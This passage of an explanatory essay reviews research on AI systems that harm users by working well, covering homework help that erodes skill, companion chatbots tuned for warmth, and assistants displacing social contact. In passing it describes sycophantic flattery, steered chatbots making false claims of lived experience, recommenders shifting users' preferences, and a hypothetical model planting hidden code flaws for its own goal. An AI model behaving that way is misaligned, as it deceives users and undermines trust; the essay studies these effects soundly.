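# When AI Harms People by Working Well

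## What it means for an AI system to do harm by working well

Harm from success, as used here, is harm that an AI system causes by performing its task well, rather than through an error, a breakdown or a forbidden output. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to solve a quadratic equation for algebra homework, copies down the wrong root it gives and loses the mark. That harm comes from a malfunction. Another student gets correct, clearly explained solutions every evening for a term, then finds in the exam that she cannot solve a quadratic alone. Her chatbot did what its developer built it to do, and she would have given every answer a thumbs-up.

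The second student's outcome is not inevitable. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research indicating that AI help can weaken a student's understanding, but can also support it when designers make room for the student's own reasoning.

### A working definition

A harm counts as harm from success when three conditions hold.

1. The output meets the standard set for the task. The algebra is correct, or the message of comfort is kind and breaks no rule.
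2. The user is content with the output at the time.
3. The harm runs through the performance itself.

The last condition decides most cases. If a homework chatbot leaks its users' names, the leak is unrelated to the quality of its answers, even if the answers are right and the students are happy. The second student's trouble arose because the answers were good. A chatbot that got every third equation wrong would have sent her back to the textbook, and she would have practised without meaning to. So a rough check is to ask whether a worse system would have done less of this particular damage, though it would presumably have done some other damage instead.

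The definition excludes plain errors because their output doesn't meet the standard. Misuse has to be excluded separately, since a fraudster can ask for a letter to pensioners and get a very well-written one. The harm in that case comes from what the fraudster wanted done, and developers already have rules and tests for that. Persuasion is a borderline case that depends largely on who set the chatbot to persuade and whether the person talking to it knew.

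The definition also leaves out models that pursue their own goals, which the chatbot in the algebra case need not have. A model that planted a hidden flaw in a user's code to serve a goal it had picked up in training would be a serious problem, but of a different kind.

It can be hard to tell whether an AI system did harm by working well or by making an error. One example is sycophancy, which is what researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If a flattering answer pleases the user but is bad advice by the developer's own standard, the harm comes from an ordinary error. Where the standard is vague, as it usually is for comfort or personal advice, people can reasonably disagree about whether the system made an error.

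### How assistants learn what people like

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to act as an assistant. For much of that further training, they show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. Each choice is a preference signal, as is a rating or a click in a finished product. Companies hire people for this work. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers.

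Nobody can compare millions of replies by hand, so developers commonly train a second model on the choices people have made between replies. This preference model scores a reply by roughly predicting how much a person would like it. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. Some methods skip the preference model and adjust the assistant directly on people's comparisons.

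Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that training on people's ratings works well when a person can judge success at once, such as whether a reply followed the instructions or whether code runs. It works less well when the result arrives later. A student may rate a chatbot's answer within a minute but not take the exam for months. Anderson and colleagues call this difficulty credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions contributed to a late result. By the time the student fails, she has had hundreds of exchanges with the chatbot, and her teacher, her textbook and a bad night's sleep may also have affected her result. Even a developer who learned of the failure could hardly tell which reply caused it. Because ratings are plentiful and immediate, training relies on them, which Denton and colleagues call alignment myopia.

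Besides preference signals, developers train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests, and Anthropic also trains Claude towards a written statement of values. Checkable tasks make the model's answers right more often, but they do not measure what the student can do without those answers.

### What safety tests check, and what they leave out

Before releasing a model, developers run safety tests that look for wrong, forbidden or unreliable outputs. This can be called failure-focused testing. For Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic sent the model clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and counted the share of replies that did not help with the harm. The share was 94.67% for the model on its own and 99.53% on the company's chat service, where standing safety instructions precede each conversation. The model needlessly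 refused 0% and 0.34%, respectively, of a matching set of harmless but delicate requests. To test longer conversations, Anthropic had another Claude model play a user who tried to steer the conversation step by step towards something harmful.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra similarly reports that the model gave safer replies to unsafe requests than an earlier model did, with fewer unnecessary refusals.

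Tests like these reveal problems that developers need to know about. In the Claude results, for example, reviewers found that the model would sometimes decline an explicit question about illegal drugs and then give practical details on closely related matters. But the second student's chatbot would easily pass such tests. She asks for nothing harmful, the chatbot never refuses her, and a separate test of mathematical skill would show that the algebra is correct.

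The testers grade the text that the model produces, but the harm, if there is one, happens to the reader. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a grader can find manipulative language in a reply, but only measuring the user can show whether the language changed the user's decision. Similarly, a warm reply may or may not foster an unhealthy attachment. The paper adds that standard tests assume one universal user, although a teacher checking a worksheet and a pupil trying to avoid doing it may type the same question.

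Even tests designed to measure dependence can share this limit. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card introduced an evaluation of "emotional reliance". Its main metric records whether the model avoided replies that violate company policy on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. This is a sensible check, but it still grades only text. Ibrahim and colleagues note, however, that once experiments with people have tied a certain pattern of replies to a certain effect, testers can look for the pattern alone, which is far cheaper.

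Evaluations also tend to miss harm that builds up over time. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish compositional behaviour, where each reply looks benign but the repetition does harm, from emergent behaviour, which appears only after several turns. Longer simulated conversations can catch emergent behaviour, but they are much less useful for detecting a habit that forms over a school term. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) try to fill part of this gap. They argue that prevailing evaluations focus on task capability and offer no systematic way to assess effects on users. Their benchmark marks a model down for completing a student's task without any teaching, which is real progress in defining good performance. However, its conversations last only six turns and use a simulated user, so they cannot measure whether a real student's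 algebra gets worse.

Records of harm after release have a similar gap. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be "sudden". Li and colleagues warn that harms that build up without a single triggering event are unlikely to appear there. Finding few such harms in incident counts is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

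Finally, the scores don't measure how people would have fared without the system. Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every night and feels better for it. The chatbot may have done him only good if he would otherwise have sat in silence, but if he would have phoned his sister, it has displaced something that did him good. The transcripts could be identical in both cases. The comparison can just as easily favor a chatbot, since a student with no tutor and no patient parent might have given up on algebra without one.

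Developers make such comparisons where they fear misuse. To judge whether Claude could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic asked experts to rate its "uplift" from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means that the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and a 4 means that it offered rare insights on a par with a world-leading expert's. The scale therefore measures what the model adds to what a person could find without it. The harmful-request tests in the same document don't compare what an ordinary user can do, or whom they still see, with the same for someone who never had the model.

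### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

Engineers met a version of this problem in factories and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at industrial plants where a computer had taken over most of the control work. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, usually watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong.

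Operators need skill to take over from the automation, but the automation has removed the practice that maintained it. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge observes that physical skills fade with disuse, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become an inexperienced one again. Knowledge also suffers, because people quickly retrieve only what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators are also likely to have to take over when the plant is malfunctioning, which requires more skill than usual.

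The argument covers two losses that are easily confused: deskilling, in which a person loses an ability they already had, and never acquiring the ability at all. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they rarely require human intervention. Where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice in the normal course of work. The loss of skill therefore grows with the quality of the automation, as the third condition of the definition requires.

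The parallel with Bainbridge's operators has limits. They are the backup for the machine, so their lost skill becomes dangerous when the machine fails. The accident happens only if the machine first works well enough for them to lose the skill and then fails. Some lost skills are never needed again. Someone who will never have to solve another quadratic unaided loses little by forgetting how, so whether the second student has been harmed depends on whether she has an exam or a physics course ahead of her.

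In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) found something close to Bainbridge's pattern when they followed an AI tool for planning radiation treatment through its first year in a hospital system. Planning became 15% faster and clinicians reported more confidence, but after some months a specialist told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." Ehsan and colleagues call such changes asymptomatic because they don't show up in the usual performance metrics. The study was qualitative, so it is good evidence of what clinicians noticed in themselves but weaker evidence of how much skill they had lost.

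### Is it just a badly specified goal?

A sceptic can object that harm from success is a contradiction in terms. If a chatbot leaves a student unable to do algebra, it failed at what mattered, and the developer wrote down the wrong goal. On this view, every harm is a failure under a better specification. Computer scientists call this problem specification failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, describes how instructions, reward functions and performance measures can omit consequences that turn out to be important once a system acts. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) comes close to the sceptic's objection when it treats rewards for actions that go against a user's true preferences as a failure of alignment.

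Much of this objection is right. A system can only work well by some standard, so the definition has to mention one. If the standard is that the student can solve quadratics alone in June, the second chatbot fails it. The objection also points to the likely remedy, since a developer who wants a different outcome will have to account for the student's later ability in the training or the instructions.

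But testers can only test against a written specification, and nobody will write the clause about June without some reason to think that June is a problem. Checking answers against the key catches a wrong root, but even the strictest marking of individual answers won't reveal the lost practice. To find it, a tester has to compare the student, weeks later and without the chatbot, with a student who never had it. Calling both cases "failures" is harmless as philosophy, but it is a poor guide to what to measure because it suggests that a stricter version of the existing tests would catch both.

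There is some indirect evidence that the familiar kind of failure gets more attention. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to the US securities regulator. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which systems err, break down or come under attack, but for 2% of social system harms, such as damage to the information ecosystem. The gap is weak evidence on its own, because social system harms overlap only partly with harm from success and securities law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors.

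The repairs also differ. If the solver gives wrong roots, an engineer makes it more accurate. More accuracy would not help the second student and might make things worse by giving her even less reason to check the work herself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that investigators need to trace a failure to the specification, the learning or the execution before they blame the objective.

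There is also probably no better specification at the level of single replies. An accountant who asks for the same root wants the number and loses nothing by getting it, so a rule that withheld answers to help the student would fail the accountant. Appealing to what each user truly prefers has a different problem, which is that preferences change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* criticises systems that take a user's current preferences as a fixed target, and cites work on recommender systems that gain an incentive to shift people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. After a term of perfect answers, the student may no longer want to do algebra herself. The chatbot would then be satisfying her new preferences very well, and a developer would have to decide whether to judge it by them.

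## Companion chatbots and attachment over weeks of use

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to for company, as they would to a friend or partner. Some products are made for this purpose. Replika gives its users a virtual friend, and Character.AI lets them pick from characters that other users have created. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, in which 33% had turned to AI for company or comfort in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, and 4% did so daily.

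A transcript of pleasant conversations doesn't show whether they did the user any good. To find out, Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a randomised trial. They varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people and followed the effects for four weeks.

### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish wanting, the drive to repeat an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives. The two usually go together, but a long-time smoker may go out in the rain to buy cigarettes that give them little pleasure. Addiction researchers have used the distinction to study drugs and gambling, and Kirk and colleagues applied it to chatbots.

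They measured liking by asking participants after every conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, on scales from 0 to 100. They measured wanting mainly through a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which they call separation distress. One statement is weak evidence for a claim about motivation, and feeling sad that something is over isn't quite the same as wanting to go back to it. They also asked participants how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. At the end, participants could either leave at once or stay longer to say goodbye to the chatbot.

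### Steering vectors

Kirk and colleagues needed chatbots that differed in friendliness and in as little else as possible. They altered the model's internal processing with a steering vector instead of using written instructions, which a user can undo by asking the chatbot to be friendlier or more businesslike.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and passes them through a stack of layers until the last one yields a prediction of the next word. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's replies towards some trait. In symbols, the activations *a* become

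*a*′ = *a* + λ*v*

where *v* is the vector and the multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of it to add. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 it receives one full copy of the vector. A λ of −1 subtracts a copy, which pushes the replies the other way.

To find *v*, the researchers had language models write example conversations and assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies from them. One reply in each pair was written to build a relationship with the user, for instance through humour, expressions of feeling or personal disclosures, while the other was formal and detached. Training then adjusted *v* until adding it made the friendly reply more probable and the detached one less so, and subtracting it did the opposite. The training did not change the underlying model, Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-70B.

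The method seems to have worked. In a calibration study with 297 people, ratings of the chatbot's warmth rose linearly with λ, and the replies stayed about as coherent. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the range used in the trial, most scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's. When simulated users asked for a change of style halfway through a conversation, strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models with written instructions shifted by about four points.

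However, the model's average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest, over a slightly wider range of settings. The friendly replies could also include false claims of lived experience. A strict developer would count both the sycophancy and the false claims as errors. So the trial is not a pure case of harm from an AI working well, because participants got warmth mixed with some flattery and some pretence, and the results can't separate their effects.

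### Four weeks of conversation

In the main study, participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people on each. They also randomly assigned half the participants to choose from a menu of emotional and personal topics, such as health, career and relationships, and the other half to debate British policy questions with the chatbot, which argued in favour of the policy. Finally, they randomised whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this memory made little difference to most outcomes. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. Dropout did not differ between the groups.

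A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session with the chatbot and answered a follow-up survey after a month without it.

The main analysis compares the two settings above zero with the two below it, here called warm and cold for short.

| Outcome in the four-week study | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging (0–100) | +7.4 |
| Likeable (0–100) | +5.4 |
| Helpful (0–100) | +0.2, no reliable difference |
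| Separation distress (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00, no reliable difference |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, no reliable difference |

The averages for liking don't show that the advantage of warm chatbots shrank over time. In the first session, people found warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing fonder of the cold chatbots, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. The rest came from ratings of the warm chatbots, which fell by 0.17 points per session as the novelty wore off. The difference in helpfulness ratings between warm and cold chatbots showed no such drift.

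This is direct evidence for the worry about preference signals, because a developer who asks people to compare replies collects their opinions when warmth looks best. The preference shrank, but after a month people still found the warm chatbots somewhat more engaging.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Separation distress rose in every arm, by about 1.9 points a week, and faster with warmer chatbots. Much of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so the statement about being sad presumably meant more to them than it had on earlier Fridays. That could explain part of the general rise, but not the gap between warm and cold chatbots, since everyone's access ended after the same four weeks. Participants also felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and this decline was steeper with warmer ones. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with human relationships,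 in which the early excitement also fades but a healthy attachment deepens and brings benefits.

At the end, 44% of participants chose to stay and say goodbye. They reported far more separation distress than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). Overall, participants were not reliably more likely to say goodbye to warm chatbots than to cold ones, because they also said goodbye to the coldest version fairly often. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt more negative afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% at the other settings.

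A month of warm rather than cold conversation had no comparable effect on people's health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being into a score for emotional health, and items on loneliness and social contact into one for social health. They found no detectable difference in either score. The null result is fairly informative because the 95% interval for emotional health is narrow, from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. It is evidence against large harm from warmth over a month, and equally against the hope that a friendlier chatbot makes people less lonely. Warm chatbots slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

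Conversation topic mattered more for health than the chatbot's warmth did. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They also relied more on the chatbot and intended more strongly to seek AI companionship later.

### Which of these effects are causal

Random assignment supports causal claims about warm chatbots compared with cold ones, and about emotional topics compared with political ones, but it doesn't show whether emotional conversations did harm or political ones did good. To investigate that, Kirk and colleagues compared the four-week participants with people who had only one session. Those who talked about emotions for a month had about the same emotional health as the single-session group, while those who debated policy did better. (The paper reports an advantage of 0.09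 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25, which is so lopsided that one of the figures is probably a misprint.) The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may have done no direct damage but taken up time that people could have spent on something better for them.

But participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool, and people who agree to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may differ from people who agree to a single session and a follow-up. The same caution applies to the findings that the four-week group had twice the odds of saying goodbye to the chatbot and a greater desire for future companionship. Kirk and colleagues label these comparisons non-causal.

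The researchers did randomise warmth within the single-session group, and it had no detectable effect on the desire for AI companionship a month later (1.3 points, compared with 5.8 in the four-week study). This suggests that repeated use matters, although the comparison is again between two separate studies.

The trial did not randomly assign anyone to avoid AI, so the table only compares one kind of chatbot with another. The studies ran between April and June, so a general change in mood over the month could be partly due to the weather.

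### The dose that people liked best

In the trial, people found moderately warm chatbots, at around λ = 0.5, the most engaging, and attachment and the desire for future companionship also peaked there. At λ = 1, people liked the chatbot less and grew less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort some people feel when a robot looks almost human. The trial tested only five settings, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain, but the drop at λ = 1 is clear.

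This complicates the idea that a more capable AI system is a more harmful one. The model's test scores barely moved across the range of λ, so a change of manner in one fairly modest model was enough to change how attached people became. Attachment also didn't keep rising with the trait. The gushing version at λ = 1 was worse company, and people found it easier to let go of, which fits the rough check from the previous section that a worse system would do less of this particular damage. In this trial, attachment tracked how much people liked the chatbot, which peaked in the middle of the range.

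A developer who adjusts a chatbot's warmth to please users would therefore tend to end up near the peak without intending to create attachment. The industry shows signs of heading that way. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 behaved roughly like their own model at λ = 0.28. This comparison is approximate because it relies on another model's scores for one reply to each of 100 prompts. More capable models may also learn to find the most appealing level of warmth for each user, which would restore the link between capability and attachment, but the trial did not test this.

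### One more person in every 23

Averages can hide a minority who fare badly, so the researchers also sorted participants by how their own ratings changed over the month. Liking and wanting both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% liked it less but wanted it more, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a signal of dependency.

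They expressed the effect of warmth on this last pattern as a "number needed to harm", the epidemiological term for how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected. It is one divided by the difference in risk between the exposed and comparison groups. The number was 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones, so warm chatbots raised the share of people with the pattern by about 4.3 percentage points (1/23).

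The figure means about one additional case for every 23 people who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, not that the other 22 were fine. Kirk and colleagues also report that warmth multiplied the odds of the pattern by 1.28. Together with a gap of 4.3 percentage points, this implies rates of roughly 21% with a cold chatbot and 25% with a warm one. Out of 23 people, about five would show the pattern with a cold chatbot and about six with a warm one.

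The estimate is also imprecise. The researchers tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.025. The corresponding two-sided 95% interval would run from about zero to nearly 9 percentage points, so the true number could be 12 or in the hundreds. The classification is coarse too, because it uses the direction of each person's trend and ignores its size. Someone whose liking fell slightly while her sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone in real trouble.

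The effect was larger when warmth and emotional topics were combined, as they usually are in a companion app. Compared with a cold chatbot and political topics, this combination had a number needed to harm of 11, meaning about one more person developed the pattern for every 11 exposed. That is a difference of about 9 percentage points, and the statistical evidence for it was stronger (p = 0.002). Neither figure measures how many people would develop the pattern if they used a companion chatbot rather than none.

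### Relief from loneliness

The best evidence of benefit comes from shorter experiments. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people talk to a companion chatbot every day for a week and measured their loneliness around each session. According to Moen's summary in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), 922 people completed the study, and those with the chatbot were less lonely afterwards than the control group on four of the seven days. In the same series of experiments, a chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Feeling heard explained more of the effect than how well the chatbot performed.

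In the week-long study, 23% of the people with the chatbot dropped out, against 14% of the controls. If the people it didn't help were the most likely to leave, the results would overstate its benefit. De Freitas and colleagues matched the two groups on demographics, which is sensible but can't correct for people leaving because they were disappointed. They also found that people who sent more messages had a larger drop in loneliness, which could mean that talking more helps or that people who are being helped talk more.

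The relief is probably real, and it is consistent with the temporary improvement in mood that Kirk and colleagues found. An hour of feeling less lonely is worth having for someone with nobody to call at two in the morning. But a week of sessions is too short to show whether people become less lonely in the long term.

Two longer experiments suggest that the effects of companion chatbots may remain small over weeks of use. One of them, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), randomly assigned people to a companion chatbot or a control condition for 21 days and found no significant average effect, good or bad, on their social health or relationships. People with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way said it had a greater effect on how they interacted with family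 and friends.

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, compared a chatbot with a human alternative, which most companion studies leave out. For two weeks, participants exchanged daily texts with a chatbot or another person, or wrote a short journal entry. The researchers designed the chatbot, Sam, using principles from research on good relationships. The other person was a randomly chosen first-year university student. Texting the student did more to reduce participants' loneliness than texting Sam.

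The result bears on displacement, the worry that a lonely man will talk to a chatbot when he might otherwise have phoned his sister. If an evening with Sam replaces an evening with a fellow student, the participant loses something even though nothing was wrong with Sam's replies. But Li, Folk and colleagues gave each participant a stranger who was willing to text, which lonely people often don't have.

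### Lonely people seek out chatbots

Several surveys have found that people who use chatbots for companionship are lonelier or have lower well-being than others. Chatbot use may cause these problems, but the problems could equally lead people to use chatbots, which is called reverse causation. A made-up example shows how much reverse causation can distort the results.

If lonely people are more likely to use companion chatbots, a survey can seem to show that the chatbots cause loneliness even when they don't. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, that half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others use a chatbot, and that it has no effect on anyone. Of the 180 users, 100 (56%) would be lonely, compared with 100 of the 820 non-users (12%). A survey would find users more than four times as likely to be lonely. Even if the chatbot ended loneliness for a quarter of its lonely users,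 75 of the 180 (42%) would still be lonely, and the survey would still seem to show harm.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Companionship use was associated with lower well-being whether the researchers identified it from people's stated purpose, these descriptions or the donated chats.

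Overall, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being in two of the three analyses. But naming companionship as the main purpose was more strongly linked to low well-being among people who used chatbots more intensively and among those who confided in them more. These two patterns did not hold for the other measures of companionship that the researchers could test.

Zhang and colleagues also found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, as we would expect if isolation leads people to companion chatbots. Their measure of well-being includes questions on loneliness, social support and belonging, so someone who came to Character.AI because she had few friends would have started with a low score. They say that they cannot establish cause. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable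 Users, Stanford Study Finds*, however, Diyi Yang, the professor whose laboratory ran the study, said that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", which a survey taken at one point in time can't show.

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had a stronger design because it was randomised. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. An early version of the paper reported small differences between these conditions, such as less loneliness among people who used a voice. Moen reports that the revised version found no significant differences between the assigned conditions.

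People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day still ended up lonelier, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavier users may have differed from lighter users in other ways. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, with a range from about one minute to 28. The analysis accounts for how lonely people were at the start, but it can't account for changes in their lives during the study. For example, someone whose boyfriend leaves in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier by the fourth.

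*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the same trial were, on the whole, slightly less lonely after the four weeks and also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot eased loneliness and kept people at home. They point out that holidays or the season could have produced both changes.

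Following the same people for longer helps separate cause from effect, because a cause has to come first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year to see whether chatbot use predicted later changes in loneliness, and whether loneliness predicted later changes in use.

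Folk and Dunn found that increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness when loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn suggest that loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, which may then make them lonelier, but they urge caution because the analyses were exploratory. Their caution seems right, since the evidence that chatbots increase loneliness rests on one survey question and the effect disappears with the better measure.

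A two-year study of Replika users, described in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, also found mixed results. It combined interviews with Reddit posts. Users described real support, but their posts showed increasing signs of distress. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, suggests that a companion with unlimited patience makes human relationships seem more demanding. That would be a clear case of a product causing harm by working well, since Replika is meant to be patient. But the posts may also show more distress because people post more about Replika when their lives are going badly.

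Moen describes a study that surveyed 1,200 college students in China three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next survey, but they were also more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness later. The direct benefit appeared only among students who already had strong support from other people.

### Attachment, addiction and harm

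A critical review of 12 studies of social robots and chatbots concluded that the evidence falls short of showing that users develop either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, as psychology strictly defines them. Researchers and journalists often use both terms more loosely when they describe chatbot users. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors published the review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, and Dolan (2026) reports on it in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*.

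In attachment theory, someone who is attached to another person wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world and is upset by separation. Addiction involves losing control over a habit, which crowds out other priorities or continues despite real harm. Turning to a chatbot for reassurance after a bad day meets neither standard. The review's original search records did not survive, and its set of studies is not exhaustive. It also covers work only up to 2025, so it is better evidence that earlier researchers used "attachment" and "addiction" loosely than that nobody is addicted.

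Other researchers more readily use the word "addiction". In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) list "pseudosocial companions" as one of three types, alongside escapist roleplay and "epistemic rabbit holes", though they too say that chatbot addiction is poorly understood.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues does not show addiction by the stricter standard. They measured distress at separation and some reliance on the chatbot, but participants used it for ten minutes a day because the researchers asked them to, so the trial can hardly reveal a loss of control. Kirk and colleagues think displacement may describe their results better than addiction does. They also note that reports of mental health crises suggest worse outcomes for some vulnerable users, but their sample of the general population would contain few such people.

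It is less clear whether attachment is a harm when the user's health does not suffer. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) define a companion as harmful if it leaves its user worse off overall than she would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. They do not count a failure to benefit as harm. By that definition, Kirk and colleagues found no harm to health from warm chatbots compared with cold ones, but they had no randomised comparison with people who used no chatbot.

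Besides health, Knox and colleagues' list includes autonomy, the ability to set and pursue one's own ends. They distinguish what a person desires from what she would like to desire, and their example is handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but wants to quit. A companion chatbot can fail its user in the same way by satisfying a growing desire for its company that she would rather not have. In the trial, desire for the chatbot grew over a month. Although 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study, none of its main measures recorded whether they were glad to want the chatbot more.

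## Everyday assistants and time spent with other people

Few people use ChatGPT mainly for company. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million conversations in which 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance and 23.9% for writing. But an assistant that only suggests recipes and repairs spreadsheets could reduce the time its users spend with other people, because people used to get that help from each other.

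To find out, Zhao and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and half for one day. Some of the same researchers had run the survey of Character.AI users.

### Two rival predictions

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to plan a week of dinners and gets the plan in two minutes instead of half an hour. She might spend the saved time with friends. If so, useful help is good for her social life, and taking the assistant away should leave her with less time for other people.

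Or she might otherwise have phoned her mother for a recipe and talked for half an hour, mostly about other things. In that case the assistant has displaced a conversation, and removing the assistant should bring the conversation back. Zhao and colleagues add that displacement can be incidental, when an assistant takes over a task that would have brought people together even though nobody was asking for help.

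Separate evidence shows that AI saves people time, but there is less evidence that they spend it with friends. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) tracked browsing on the home computers of over 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They used each household's browsing before ChatGPT existed to predict whether it would adopt the chatbot, which helped them separate the effects of adoption from the existing habits of keen adopters. Adoption did not change how long people spent on productive tasks online, but it more than quadrupled their leisure browsing, an estimate large enough to treat with some caution. The data do not cover what people did offline.

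Workers seem to use most of the time AI saves them to make their day easier. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers and found that AI cut its users' working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. They spent most of the saved time on leisure at work, which might include chatting with colleagues.

### Fourteen days without an assistant

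Earlier experiments had mostly given people a chatbot and observed the effects. Dora Zhao told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that the team wanted to study sustained use by taking assistants away, because they were already so common.

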